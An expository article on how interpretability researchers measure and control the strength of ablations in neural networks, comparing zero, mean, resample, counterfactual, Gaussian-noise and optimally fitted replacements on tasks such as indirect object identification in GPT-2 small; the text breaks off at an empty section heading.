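# How Much Does an Ablation Remove? Measuring and Controlling the Strength of Interventions on Neural Networks

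## What an ablation is and what it is meant to show

An ablation is an experiment that overwrites some internal part of a trained neural network while the network processes an input, destroying the information that part carried. The experimenter then compares the altered output with the normal one. Ablation is a standard tool of mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to reverse engineer the computations inside trained networks. If a language model can no longer complete a certain kind of sentence after a part is ablated, researchers usually conclude that the part helped to complete it, and they use the size of the drop in performance to measure the part's importance. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (Kousar and Zia, 2026), a study of image classifiers, points out that ablation scores also guide the pruning of components from networks, so a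 misleading score can lead an engineer to remove the wrong component.

### The parts that researchers ablate

Most of the relevant experiments use transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. It turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. A run from input to prediction is called a forward pass, and the numbers that a part of the network produces during the run are its activations.

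Much ablation work relies on the description of transformers in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Each token position has a running vector, the residual stream, and each layer adds its output to that vector. At any depth, the residual stream is therefore the sum of the token embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Layers pass information to each other only through this stream. What one layer adds stays available to every later layer unless a layer in between adds its negative.

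Two kinds of layer alternate. An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel, and each head moves information from one token position to another. If h_ij is head j of layer i and x_i is the residual stream entering that layer, the stream afterwards is

x_i + Σ_j h_ij(x_i).

Much of this research relies on GPT-2 small, an early language model with 124 million parameters. It has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, or 144 heads in all. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) block follows each attention layer and processes each position separately. Each unit in the block, called a neuron, produces a single number that scales a fixed vector, which the block adds to the stream.

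Removing one head means dropping its term from the sum over heads, but code does not usually compute the sum in that form. It stacks the outputs of all the heads and multiplies the stack by a single output matrix, which mixes them. Zeroing a head's slice of the stack before this multiplication removes that head. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found existing code that zeroed a slice of the same size after the multiplication, which removed a small part of every head's output instead. On a word-copying task in GPT-2 small, the importance scores from this code had a correlation of only 0.057 with the scores from the correct version, and the two versions shared none of their five most important heads.

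Researchers also ablate units smaller than a head or a block, such as individual neurons. However, *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) describes neurons that respond to several unrelated concepts, such as cats and cars. One proposed explanation is that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons by assigning concepts to overlapping combinations of neurons. Individual coordinates of the residual stream are even less meaningful, because rotating the whole space, along with every matrix that acts on it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Many experiments therefore target a direction, which is a weighted combination of coordinates. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026), neurons and directions each contribute a fixed vector multiplied by a coefficient that depends on the input, and an ablation overwrites that coefficient.

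### Graphs, circuits and the do-notation

Since every part can draw on the output of every earlier part, researchers represent the model as a directed graph without loops. The nodes are the parts, and an edge runs from one node to another if the first's output can enter the second's input, even if they are many layers apart. The graph of GPT-2 small in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) has about 32,000 edges.

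The researcher chooses how fine to make the graph. The models in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) have between 234 and 1,188 nodes if a node is an attention head or an MLP block, and between 229,376 and 350,208 if a node is an MLP neuron.

A circuit is a subset of this graph that researchers hold responsible for a particular behaviour, and its complement is everything else in the model. To find out what a circuit does on its own, one ablates the complement and runs the model. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, write this as

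F(x) = M(x | do(a = ã)), for every activation a outside the circuit C.

Here M is the model, x is the input, a is the normal activation and ã is the value that replaces it, which might be zero, an average, the activation from another input, noise or a fitted constant. The term "do" comes from causal inference and means that the experimenter sets a to ã regardless of what the earlier parts of the model would have produced. Everything upstream of the intervention stays the same, and the model recomputes everything downstream from the altered state. The same notation covers ablating a single head or the circuit itself; only the set of overwritten activations changes.

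The ablated set can contain nodes or edges. Ablating a node changes the value that every later part receives, while ablating an edge changes it only for the part at the end of that edge, and the rest of the model still gets the original. An edge ablation therefore disturbs fewer pathways and tests a more specific claim.

When ã is an activation recorded on another input, the technique is called activation patching. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) distinguishes it from ablation because it allows more control, whereas Miller and colleagues count it as one kind of ablation. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, a model processes "The Colosseum is in", and its activations carry the information that the text is English, that the landmark is the Colosseum and that the sentence concerns a location. Zeroing an activation will change the answer if any of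 these facts passed through it. Patching in the activation from "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark.

### The indirect object identification task

The most studied circuit in a language model belongs to a small grammatical task. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, call it indirect object identification, or IOI. A sentence introduces two people, mentions one of them again as the giver of something, and breaks off before naming the recipient:

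| | Prompt | Correct next word |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to | Mary |
| Corrupted | When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to | John |

A simple procedure for solving the task is to collect the names, discard the one that occurs twice and output the other. Wang and colleagues generated prompts from 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects, and they traced the behaviour in GPT-2 small to a circuit of 26 attention heads. Three groups of heads in the circuit correspond roughly to the steps of the procedure. Duplicate token heads are active at the second "John" and detect that the name has already appeared. S-inhibition heads (S for the subject, John) pass this information to the last position in the sentence, where they reduce later heads' attention to "John". Name mover heads then copy the remaining name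 to the output. The circuit also contains negative name mover heads, which push the output away from the correct name.

The corrupted prompt in the table replaces the second mention of the subject with the other name, which changes the right answer. This follows Zhang and Nanda (2023), *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. Wang and colleagues instead use sentences with three unrelated names, so there is no right answer.

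The choice of corrupted prompt affects what an experiment can detect. Suppose the corrupted prompt swaps the names throughout, giving "John and Mary", then "Mary". The right answer changes from Mary to John, but it still comes first in the sentence. A part that tracks only the answer's position therefore has the same activation in both prompts, and patching it would show no effect. This would be a serious omission, since Wang and colleagues found that the S-inhibition heads transmit both the identity and the position of the repeated name, and position has the larger effect.

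### Measuring the output

A language model first computes a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by dividing each token's exp(logit) by the sum of exp(logit) over all tokens. Four measures based on logits or probabilities recur throughout the literature. In the table, P_M is the probability under the intact model and P_F is the probability under the ablated model.

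| Measure | Definition on the clean prompt | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | share of prompts on which "Mary" is the top token | changes only when the top token changes |
| Log-probability | log P(Mary) | also rises if both names become likelier |
| Logit difference | logit(Mary) − logit(John) | ignores the rest of the vocabulary |
| KL divergence | Σ P_M(t) · log[P_M(t) / P_F(t)], over all tokens t | counts changes that have nothing to do with the task |

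The logit difference is the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, so a value of 3.5 means that the model gives "Mary" about 33 times the probability of "John" (*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, 2023). Over 100,000 prompts, Wang and colleagues measured a mean logit difference of 3.56 in GPT-2 small. The model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, but the right name's average probability was only 49%. A later audit, *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), reported a 79.7% success rate for the same model on IOI. The two success rates are compatible if the lower one counts prompts where the right name was the most likely token in the vocabulary, and the higher one counts prompts where it was more likely than the wrong name.

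Accuracy can also fail to reflect an ablation's effect when it starts near 0% or 100%. GPT-2 small scored 0.0% on an arithmetic task that Huang used for comparison, so no ablation could have lowered its accuracy. On the copying task it scored 99.5%, with an average log-probability of −0.83 for the right word, or a typical probability of about 44%. Ablating any one of the five most important heads lowered the log-probability by 0.41 on average, which cut the typical probability to about 29%. A word with a probability of 29% can still be the model's top choice, so accuracy may not change.

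Plain probability is continuous, but it also distorts the size of an effect. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, a component that adds 2 to the logit of the right answer may raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. The logit difference, the measure they trust most, avoids this distortion because parts of a transformer act on logits mostly by addition. They warn, however, that it can mislead when an intervention damages the model indiscriminately. Such damage makes the model less certain of everything, which pulls the logit difference towards zero. On a clean prompt, this looks the same as losing information about the names.

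Ablating parts that work against the right answer, such as the negative name movers, improves the logit difference, so a circuit that leaves them out can appear to do the task as well as the full model or better. Conmy and colleagues score circuits by KL divergence, which increases whenever the ablated model's output departs from the intact model's, whether performance improves or worsens.

### Why a drop in performance is hard to interpret

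Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, write the importance of a component A as the gap

Δ(M, A) = P(M without A) − P(M),

where P is the chosen measure of performance, in their case the expected loss. The formula looks as though it isolates the contribution of A. But "M without A" is not a well-defined model. A transformer needs some value at the place where A used to be, and the gap depends on that value as well as on what A computed.

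A name mover head might add 1 to the logit difference between Mary and John on the clean prompt and subtract 1 on the corrupted prompt. If a researcher sets its output to zero, its direct contribution to the logit difference falls by 1. If the researcher patches in its output from the corrupted prompt, the contribution falls by 2, from +1 to −1, although the head is equally important in both experiments. Ahmad and colleagues describe such cases with a scale on which +1 is the normal signal, 0 is its absence and −1 is its complete reversal. They regard every conventional ablation as an uncalibrated dose on this scale.

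The replacement can itself do damage, by giving later parts of the network false information or a combination of signals that never occurred in training. Li and Janson reason that if two replacement values both contain no information about the input but one does more damage, the loss of the component cannot explain the difference. On IOI, setting a typical component's output to zero did about nine times as much damage as replacing it with the least harmful constant.

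Finally, some places in a network are fragile. Kousar and Zia observe that replacing a block's output moves the residual stream, and that the network may be sensitive at that point to any move of the same size, whatever the block computed. Similarly, Li and Subramani note that removing any set of components reduces the network's capacity, so some loss of accuracy should be expected even when those components are irrelevant to the task.

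A single score therefore runs together three questions that need separate answers:

1. How much did the intervention remove?
2. How much damage followed?
3. How much of that damage is due to the content of this particular component?

To answer the first question, a researcher has to check in the activations that the code altered the intended component, and then measure how far the new value is from the old one or how much of the relevant signal is gone. The second question is about the output, and answering it requires a measure that can still rise or fall. Even an accurate answer holds only for the set of parts that the researcher ablated. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small still performed IOI well after they ablated any single MLP block other than the first, but failed completely when they ablated all the later blocks together.

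Answering the third question requires comparing the ablation with some other disturbance, such as one of equal size at the same place or the removal of different components. The first MLP block of GPT-2 small shows why. Ablating it does serious damage on IOI, but Zhang and Nanda note that this block strongly influences the model's output whatever the task, so the damage does not by itself show that the block has a special role in keeping track of names.

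## What to put in place of the removed activation

Researchers commonly choose among five replacement values, which differ in how much of the original activation they preserve. To compare them, it helps to split an activation into two parts, as in *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models:

a(x) = μ + δ(x).

Here μ is the average activation over a reference dataset D, and δ(x) is the activation's deviation from that average on the input x. If every prompt in D is an English sentence that ends just before a name, μ contains the information that a name comes next, while δ(x) contains the information about which name it is.

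### The five values

| Replacement | Value written in place of a(x) | What it destroys | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | μ and δ(x) | nothing |
| Mean | μ, the average over D | whatever varies between the inputs in D | whatever is constant across D |
| Resample | a(x′), for a random x′ from D | the link between the activation and the current input | whatever is constant across D, and the normal spread of values |
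| Counterfactual | a(x′), where x′ is the corrupted partner of x | the details in which the two prompts differ | everything the two prompts share |
| Gaussian noise | the activation from a run with noise added to some token embeddings | much of what those tokens conveyed | what the other tokens conveyed |

Zero ablation is the simplest method to run because it needs no dataset. But Li and Subramani call zero an arbitrary value, because there is no reason to expect it to be a neutral state for a component. If a head adds roughly the same large vector on every input, later layers may have come to depend on that vector, and zeroing the head removes it along with the information about the current input. Sometimes the researcher wants complete removal. *Thinking Sparks!* used zero ablation to test whether benchmark scores depended on certain groups of heads at all, after the feasible forms of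 mean ablation had often failed to distinguish the groups. A large drop in score is therefore evidence only that the model needs the heads when nothing replaces them.

The term "mean ablation" covers procedures that remove different information, so it is undefined until the researcher names the dataset to average over. In their work on the IOI circuit, Wang and colleagues averaged activations separately at each token position, over sentences with the same templates and three unrelated names. Their replacement keeps the sentence's grammar, the position of each word and the fact that a name comes next. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) studies the same task but averages over all token positions together, so its replacement also loses the information about position. An average over ordinary web text would lose the fact that a name comes next as well.

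Like mean ablation over the same dataset, resample ablation preserves whatever is constant across that dataset, but it replaces the activation with one the component produced on another input. The later layers therefore receive specific information about the wrong prompt, which will sometimes agree with the right answer by chance.

Counterfactual ablation does not rely on a random draw, because the researcher builds the corrupted prompt to point to a different answer. It is also the most selective of the five methods, as the Colosseum and Louvre example showed. Li and Janson define a total ablation as one whose replacement value is statistically independent of the current input. Zero, mean and random resampling ablation meet this definition, but counterfactual ablation does not, because the researcher derives the corrupted prompt from the clean one. The names are also inconsistent here. Li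 and Subramani use "resample ablation" for the paired version, so readers have to check where the other input came from.

Researchers usually add Gaussian noise to the token embeddings, and the damage then spreads through the model. One procedure in *Conditional Co-Ablation* instead replaces the head's activation directly with noise that has each coordinate's usual mean and standard deviation. This approximately preserves μ, while strong noise at the embeddings may not.

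### A worked example

Suppose that a component outputs h = 4 + s. The number s is +1 or −1 with equal probability and encodes the right answer to a yes-or-no question, while the 4 is the same on every prompt. Later layers subtract the 4 and favour "yes" by whatever remains, h − 4. The right answer therefore leads the wrong one by a margin of

m = s(h − 4).

In the intact model, m = s² = 1. The right answer has probability 1/(1 + e^(−m)), or 73%, and the log-loss is log(1 + e^(−m)) = 0.31 nats (the unit of loss under natural logarithms). The table shows the results for four of the replacements.

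| Replacement | Value of h | Margin m | Average log-loss | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 + s | 1 | 0.31 | – |
| Mean | 4 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.38 |
| Resample | 4 + s′, with s′ random | 1 or −1 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| Counterfactual | 4 − s | −1 | 1.31 | 1.00 |
| Zero | 0 | 4 or −4 | 2.02 | 1.70 |

None of the four replacements passes on the true bit, yet the largest rise in loss is about four and a half times the smallest. Under mean ablation, the model gives each answer 50%. No other constant raises the loss less in this example, and Li and Janson's optimal ablation generalises the search for such a constant. Under resampling, the average margin is also zero, but the average loss is higher than under mean ablation because a wrong bit raises the loss by 0.62 nats relative to a 50% prediction, while a right bit lowers it by only 0.38. Counterfactual ablation always supplies the wrong bit.

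The large figure for zero ablation comes mostly from removing the constant 4, not from removing the bit. The later layers still subtract the 4 that the component no longer supplies, so the model favours "no" by a margin of 4 on every prompt. The loss falls to 0.02, below the intact model's loss, on the half of the prompts where "no" is right, and rises to 4.02 on the other half.

The ranking also depends on the measure. Counterfactual ablation reduces the average logit difference from 1 to −1, while mean, resample and zero ablation all reduce it to 0. The average logit difference therefore doesn't distinguish these last three, although their losses are 0.69, 0.81 and 2.02 respectively.

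The dataset used to compute the mean matters just as much. Suppose an output of 4 indicates that the prompt is a yes-or-no question, and the component outputs roughly 0 on all other text. Its mean over general text would then be close to 0, and mean ablation with that value would raise the loss by about 1.70 nats instead of 0.38.

Miller and colleagues found a similar gap between mean and resample ablation when they re-examined a circuit that recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. With the relevant information removed, the model's accuracy was 33% under mean ablation, which is chance. It was 0% under resample ablation, because the replacement activations pushed the model towards one of the other two sports.

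### How the replacement decides what belongs to a circuit

Nobody knows for certain the true circuit in a trained language model. Tracr avoids this problem by compiling short programs into the weights of tiny transformers, so the algorithm is known in advance. One compiled model, X-Proportion, computes at each position the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. For the input a, x, b, x, it outputs 0, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5.

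The model has two layers with one attention head each, and the program leaves the first attention layer and the second MLP block unused. One of the remaining edges runs from the input directly to the second attention head. The head uses this edge only to get token positions, which are the same in every input. Resampling the edge from another input therefore replaces the positional information with an identical copy, and the output does not change. Zeroing the edge destroys the information, and the model fails. The edge is therefore part of the circuit under zero ablation but not under resampling.

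This difference distorted an early test of automated circuit discovery. Conmy and colleagues developed ACDC, an algorithm that works backwards from the output. It replaces the activation on one edge at a time and permanently removes the edge if the replacement does little harm. They scored it by the area under a curve that compares true and false detections, where 1 means the algorithm separates the circuit's edges perfectly from the rest. When the replacement activations came from corrupted inputs, ACDC scored 0.679 on X-Proportion and 0.200 on a second Tracr model, which reverses lists. When they were zeros, it scored 1.000 on both.

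Miller and colleagues point out that those figures favour zero ablation because the reference circuits contained the edges needed under zero ablation. The search with corrupted inputs was therefore scored against a different circuit from the one it was meant to find. When they redefined the reference circuits as the edges needed under resampling, and made all the methods work on edges, ACDC and two competing algorithms recovered both circuits perfectly. Conmy and colleagues describe another remedy, randomising the positional embeddings in the corrupted data. Position then varies between inputs, so resampling can detect the parts that depend on it.

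Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts does not by itself define an optimal circuit, because "the ablation partly determines the task". For IOI, they advise zero ablation if the circuit should include the mechanism that determines that the output is a name, and mean ablation if it should include only the mechanism that selects the correct name. They think there is often no clearly correct method in other respects.

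In the online discussion that followed, one commenter objected that a clear enough question does determine one correct ablation. For example, asking how a model produces a behaviour from scratch calls for zero ablation. One of the researchers agreed and said they had meant the same thing. He also accepted a correction to the advice on IOI, that a mean over web text should work as well as zero for finding the mechanism that determines whether the model outputs a name.

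Both sides therefore agree that the question comes first, but it has to be more precise than "which information should go?" In the worked example, mean and resample ablation both remove the bit and keep the 4, but they give different measurements of the damage. Another proposal in the same discussion treats both methods as estimates of the model's expected performance over all the values the component might have taken. On that view, resampling with many draws measures the expected performance directly. Mean ablation measures performance at the average value, which equals the expected performance only if performance depends linearly on the activation. A single draw is a poor estimate because it favours one particular wrong answer.

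### How much the choice matters in trained models

Recent work has found that the choice of replacement has large effects in ordinary language models too. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) kept a circuit and replaced the activations in the rest of the model. The model's prediction survived in 33% of cases when the replacements were zeros and in 3% when they came from another input. Part of the reason is that zeroing the rest of the model also removes components that work against the predicted word, a problem the negative name movers illustrate. The higher survival rate under zero ablation is therefore not evidence that the circuit contributes more to the prediction.

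*Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), on adapting models to languages with little training data, reports a similar case. Under zero ablation, a group of "near-zero" heads in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model scored 69.9 for faithfulness when only those heads were kept, against 64.0 for the identified circuit. But removing the near-zero heads had an effect of only 5.6, against 16.0 for the circuit. Here too, removing interfering heads may have raised the near-zero group's faithfulness score.

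Changing the replacement value can also make a finding disappear. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that circuits extracted from one band of inputs did slightly better on that band than on others. This advantage was statistically significant in every model under resampling (p ≤ 0.028) but in none under mean ablation (p between 0.09 and 0.21). Under zero ablation it disappeared, and in two models it reversed. The researchers infer that the advantage came from the resampled activations rather than from real specialisation. The mean-ablation result is better evidence for this than the zero-ablation result, because zero ablation reduced accuracy in the larger models almost to nothing, which left little room for any advantage to show.

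Some conclusions depend less on the choice of replacement. *Conditional Co-Ablation* ranks the backup heads in GPT-2 small, which take over part of the IOI task when other heads are ablated. The ranking stayed stable under zero, mean, resample and Gaussian replacement. The score used for the ranking contrasts two runs in which the tested head receives the same replacement vector, so damage that the vector does in both runs may largely cancel out.

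### Gaussian noise against token replacement

Zhang and Nanda compared Gaussian noise with symmetric token replacement, which produces counterfactual activations by swapping a key word for a similar one. They reversed the usual direction of an ablation by running the model on a corrupted prompt, restoring the clean activation of one component at a time, and measuring how far the right answer recovered. The corruption method therefore determined the state of the rest of the model. They set the noise scale to three times the standard deviation of the token embeddings.

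Zhang and Nanda tested factual recall in GPT-2 XL on 145 pairs of prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", on which the model's accuracy was 49%. Earlier work with noise had suggested that MLP blocks in the early-middle layers retrieve such facts at the last token of the subject. Zhang and Nanda restored the MLP activations at that token in groups of five adjacent layers. Recovery peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was barely visible with token replacement. Across different group sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with token replacement.

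They do not dismiss the results from noise as illusory. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, GPT-J, token replacement gave the sharper peak. But the comparison means that a peak's height is weak evidence for where a model stores facts unless it persists when the corruption method changes.

For IOI, they corrupted the second mention of the subject in 500 prompts and restored each attention head of GPT-2 small in turn. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average effect. The table shows how many known circuit heads each method detected when effects were measured by the probability of the right name.

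| Corruption | Name movers (of 3) | Duplicate token heads (of 2) | S-inhibition heads (of 4) | Negative name movers (of 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token replacement | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Gaussian noise | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Neither method came close to recovering the whole circuit. When the measure was the probability of the right name, token replacement missed one of the two negative name movers, because it had already reduced that probability to 0.03 and a harmful head could hardly lower it further. Noise left the probability at 0.13 and detected both heads. With the logit difference as the measure, both methods detected both heads.

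The noise also made one duplicate token head wrongly appear harmful to the task, although Wang and colleagues had evidence that it helps. This head is in the first layer, where it reads the noisy embeddings directly, and its normal attention pattern largely disappeared.

Zhang and Nanda then looked at the name mover heads, which on clean prompts give an average of 0.58 of their attention to the right name. Token replacement preserved this pattern, except that the two names switched roles. Under noise, the heads split their attention almost evenly, with 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. Restoring the S-inhibition heads, which direct the name movers, recovered the full logit difference after token replacement (1.04, where 1 is the clean value) but only about half of it after noise (0.49). Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise both removes the relevant information and disrupts the mechanism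 that would use it. They call the evidence tentative, and recommend token replacement wherever a suitable substitute with the same number of tokens exists.

With token replacement, the experimenter still has to choose which tokens to replace. Changing only the second mention of the subject missed most of the name movers. When Zhang and Nanda instead corrupted the two names at their first appearance, almost every combination of method and measure found all three name movers.

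### The dispute over mean ablation

*Causal Scrubbing* (Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2022) makes the most thorough case against mean ablation. Its method uses a series of resampling tests to check a hypothesis about which parts of a network matter and what information each part carries. If the hypothesis implies that a part carries the same information on two inputs, the experimenter may swap the part's activations between them. If it implies that a part is irrelevant, the experimenter may give that part its activation from any input. Working backwards from the output, the method makes all the permitted swaps. If the hypothesis explains the behaviour, performance should stay the same.

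Chan and colleagues prefer random activations to means or zeros. A component may never output its mean value, as in the worked example, where the component outputs 3 or 5 but never 4. Training does not constrain what the model does at such a value, so the effect on performance is unpredictable. Suppose a model that estimates quantities happens to give larger answers when an irrelevant module is set to its mean. Ablating that module will then appear to help on data where the model's estimates are too low and to hurt where they are too high.

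Their last objection to mean ablation is that fixing a component at its mean removes variation that the rest of the model would have responded to. They imagine a network that normally relies on modules 1 and 2 but has learned to use module 3 whenever module 2 outputs zero. If module 2's mean output is zero, mean ablation makes the network switch to module 3, and module 2 looks irrelevant. Giving module 2 a random output instead would make the network perform worse, revealing that it uses module 2.

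Causal scrubbing can fail to reject a false hypothesis. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* gives examples in which the swaps improve the model's performance on some inputs and worsen it on others, so the average stays the same and the hypothesis passes the test.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) defend mean ablation in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, but they concede part of the case against it. At OpenAI, they trained small transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero, leaving about one in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest models. They then searched for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. During the search, they fixed the activation of every node outside the circuit at its mean over the training data. At equal training loss, the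 sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models. The circuit for quotation marks had 12 nodes and 9 edges.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits do not fully meet the standard of causal scrubbing. In early tests, they found it much harder to get good results when they set the unused nodes to random values from the training data than when they set them to their means. They reply to the first two objections that an unusual value in an irrelevant node matters only if the circuit depends on that node, and that such values should harm performance much more often than they help. Mean ablation would then tend to make circuits look worse than they are, and seldom better. To address the third objection, they ablated the circuit and left the rest of the network intact, and performance collapsed.

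They also argue that replacing activations with their mean over the training data gives more complete circuits than patching between paired prompts. One of their tasks depends on whether a variable holds a set or a string. The variable's name is the same within each pair, though it changes from pair to pair, so paired patching leaves the name intact and the circuit can omit the part of the model that copies it to the end of the prompt. Using the mean removes the name, so the circuit has to include that part. In their early experiments, paired patching gave better scores with less effort, but they found the circuits unsatisfying when they inspected them.

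The weakest step in this defence is the claim that unusual values seldom help. That may be true of nodes picked at random, but a search algorithm keeps whichever combination of ablations gives the lowest loss, so it can find the exceptions. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026), a replication on models trained on simple stories, demonstrates the problem with a nonsensical version of a pronoun task, in which the "right" next word is "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes with more than 95% accuracy, compared with around 10 nodes for a similar loss on the real task.

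This experiment does not directly refute the results of Gao and colleagues, because it used zero ablation. The author chose zero ablation because it usually gave much smaller circuits than mean ablation. The author later thought mean ablation might have produced more faithful circuits, although the circuit for matching a pronoun to a name would have needed about 100 nodes.

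## Separating lost information from misleading information

In the worked example above, zero ablation raised the loss more than four times as much as mean ablation, although neither value carried any information about the prompt. Li and Janson try to measure only the damage that comes from losing information. They ask how well, at best, the model could have done on a task without the component, and they turn this question into four conditions:

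1. The measure of performance is the average loss relative to the intact model's own predictions, usually the KL divergence, and not relative to the correct answers.
2. The experimenter changes only the component's value.
3. The replacement value carries no information about the current input.
4. Among all such values, the experimenter uses the one that does the least damage.

Under the first condition, removing a part that works against the right answer counts as damage, not as an improvement.

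### Total and partial ablation

The third condition requires a total ablation, such as zero, mean or random resample ablation. An ablation is partial if the replacement value can still depend on the input. Adding noise to an activation is partial because some of the original signal remains. Counterfactual ablation is also partial. On the IOI task, for example, Li and Janson's corrupted prompts change the names but keep the rest of the sentence, so the replacement activation still contains information about the place and the object.

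Even a mean activation can carry information about a particular prompt. IOI prompts vary in length, and if only the longest prompt reaches the last token position, the mean there is just that prompt's activation, which identifies it. Li and Janson avoid this by pooling all positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt.

### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson distinguish two ways in which a replacement can harm the model. Deletion is the loss of information that later parts would have used. Spoofing is the insertion of false information. This can make the model process the prompt as if it were a different one, or it can conflict with information from other components and so produce an internal state that the model was not trained to handle.

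They illustrate the difference with a classifier that has only two possible inputs and relies entirely on one component to tell them apart. The intact classifier always assigns probability 1 to the correct answer. If the component's information is missing and the rest of the network adjusts appropriately, the classifier assigns each answer a probability of 50%, for a loss of log 2, or 0.69 nats. If the experimenter instead inserts the component's value from the other input, the classifier assigns probability 0 to the correct answer, so the loss is infinite.

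The inserted value in this example is an ordinary activation, so a check for off-distribution activations would miss it. Such a check would also flag many harmless changes. Li and Janson point out that the activations within a layer nearly determine one another, so almost any change to one of them creates a combination that the network never produces by itself. Later layers respond to many of these combinations as they would to the original.

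### The least harmful constant

Optimal ablation replaces the component's output with a single constant, chosen to minimise the expected loss. Let

g(a) = E_x[ L( M(x | do(A = a)), M(x) ) ]

be the average loss over the task's prompts when component A always outputs a. The optimal constant a* is the value of a that minimises g, and the optimal gap is Δ_opt = g(a*).

No total ablation has a smaller gap. To prove this, let r be the replacement value used by any total ablation. This value is fixed in zero and mean ablation and random in resample ablation. Since r is independent of the prompt x, the expected loss is the average of g(r) over the possible values of r. Each g(r) is at least g(a*), so their average is too. The proof does not cover counterfactual ablation, because there r can depend on x.

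The mean is the optimal constant in the special case where the output depends linearly on the activation and the loss is squared error. Transformers are far from linear, and a* has no general formula. Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent, so the gaps they report are approximations that may be larger than the true minimum.

Suppose mean ablation of a head raises the loss by 0.05 nats and optimal ablation raises it by 0.01. Li and Janson would attribute the extra 0.04 to spoofing, since both methods remove the same information. This comes close to defining spoofing as any harm that a better constant would have avoided.

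The remaining 0.01 may still include some effect of misleading information, because some components may have no neutral value. Li and Janson acknowledge that if every possible output of a component points strongly to one answer or another, even the best constant will mislead the model on some prompts. They consider training the network with dropout, which zeroes random activations, so that zero comes to mean "no information". But this would produce a different network, probably one that spreads each computation over many components to withstand the dropout.

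### Single components on the IOI task

Li and Janson ablated each of the 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks of GPT-2 small on IOI. For each replacement, the table lists the average gap, the optimal gap as a share of the replacement's gap for the median component, and the rank correlation with counterfactual ablation. The rank correlation measures how similarly the two methods order the components by importance.

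| Replacement | Average gap | Optimal gap as a share (median) | Rank correlation with counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Mean over corrupted prompts | 0.0412 | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, about two thirds of the damage under mean ablation and nearly nine tenths under zero ablation was avoidable. The averages differ even more, with the average optimal gap only about 9% of the average gap under mean ablation. The excess must therefore be especially large for some of the components that look most important.

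The comparison with counterfactual ablation varies more across components. For the median component, the optimal gap is 88.9% of the counterfactual gap, but the average optimal gap is about 12% of the average counterfactual gap. A minority of components must account for nearly all of the difference between the two averages.

Li and Janson take their method's correlation of 0.907 with counterfactual ablation as support for it, because a well-built corrupted prompt changes little besides the information relevant to the task. Yet they also argue that counterfactual ablation involves spoofing. The correlation shows that the two methods rank components similarly, but not that either ranking is right.

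Optimal ablation needs no paired prompts, which is a practical advantage over counterfactual ablation. Counterfactual ablation works best when the two prompts match token by token, and some questions do not allow this. For example, to study the effect of the word "not", one might compare "Paris is a city" with "Paris is not a city", but the extra word shifts every later token by one position. Patching would then replace the activation at "city" in the first prompt with the one at "a" in the second.

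### Locating facts with a fitted constant

As the previous section described, the apparent location of factual recall in GPT-2 XL depends on whether researchers corrupt the subject by adding noise or swapping tokens. Li and Janson tried a third method, replacing the embeddings of the subject's tokens with a fitted constant. They then restored the clean activations of five adjacent attention layers at the last token and measured what share of the lost probability returned.

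Recovery differed more between layers with the constant than with noise. With the constant, it peaked at 42.6% for layers 30 to 34, compared with a peak of 20.2% with noise. Windows centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered an average of 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise. The results also weaken the claim that the last token of the subject is a special site for MLP blocks. Restoring the blocks at that token alone recovered more than half as much as restoring them at all the subject's tokens when noise was used (19.3% against 33.8%), but less than a third as much with the constant (11.1% against 35.2%).

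Li and Janson fitted the constants on 60% of the prompts and tested them on the rest, so memorised prompts do not explain the sharper peaks. But for each set of restored activations, they fitted the constant that made the restoration work best. This may have raised the peaks, though it makes the low values elsewhere more convincing.

### Circuits with fitted constants

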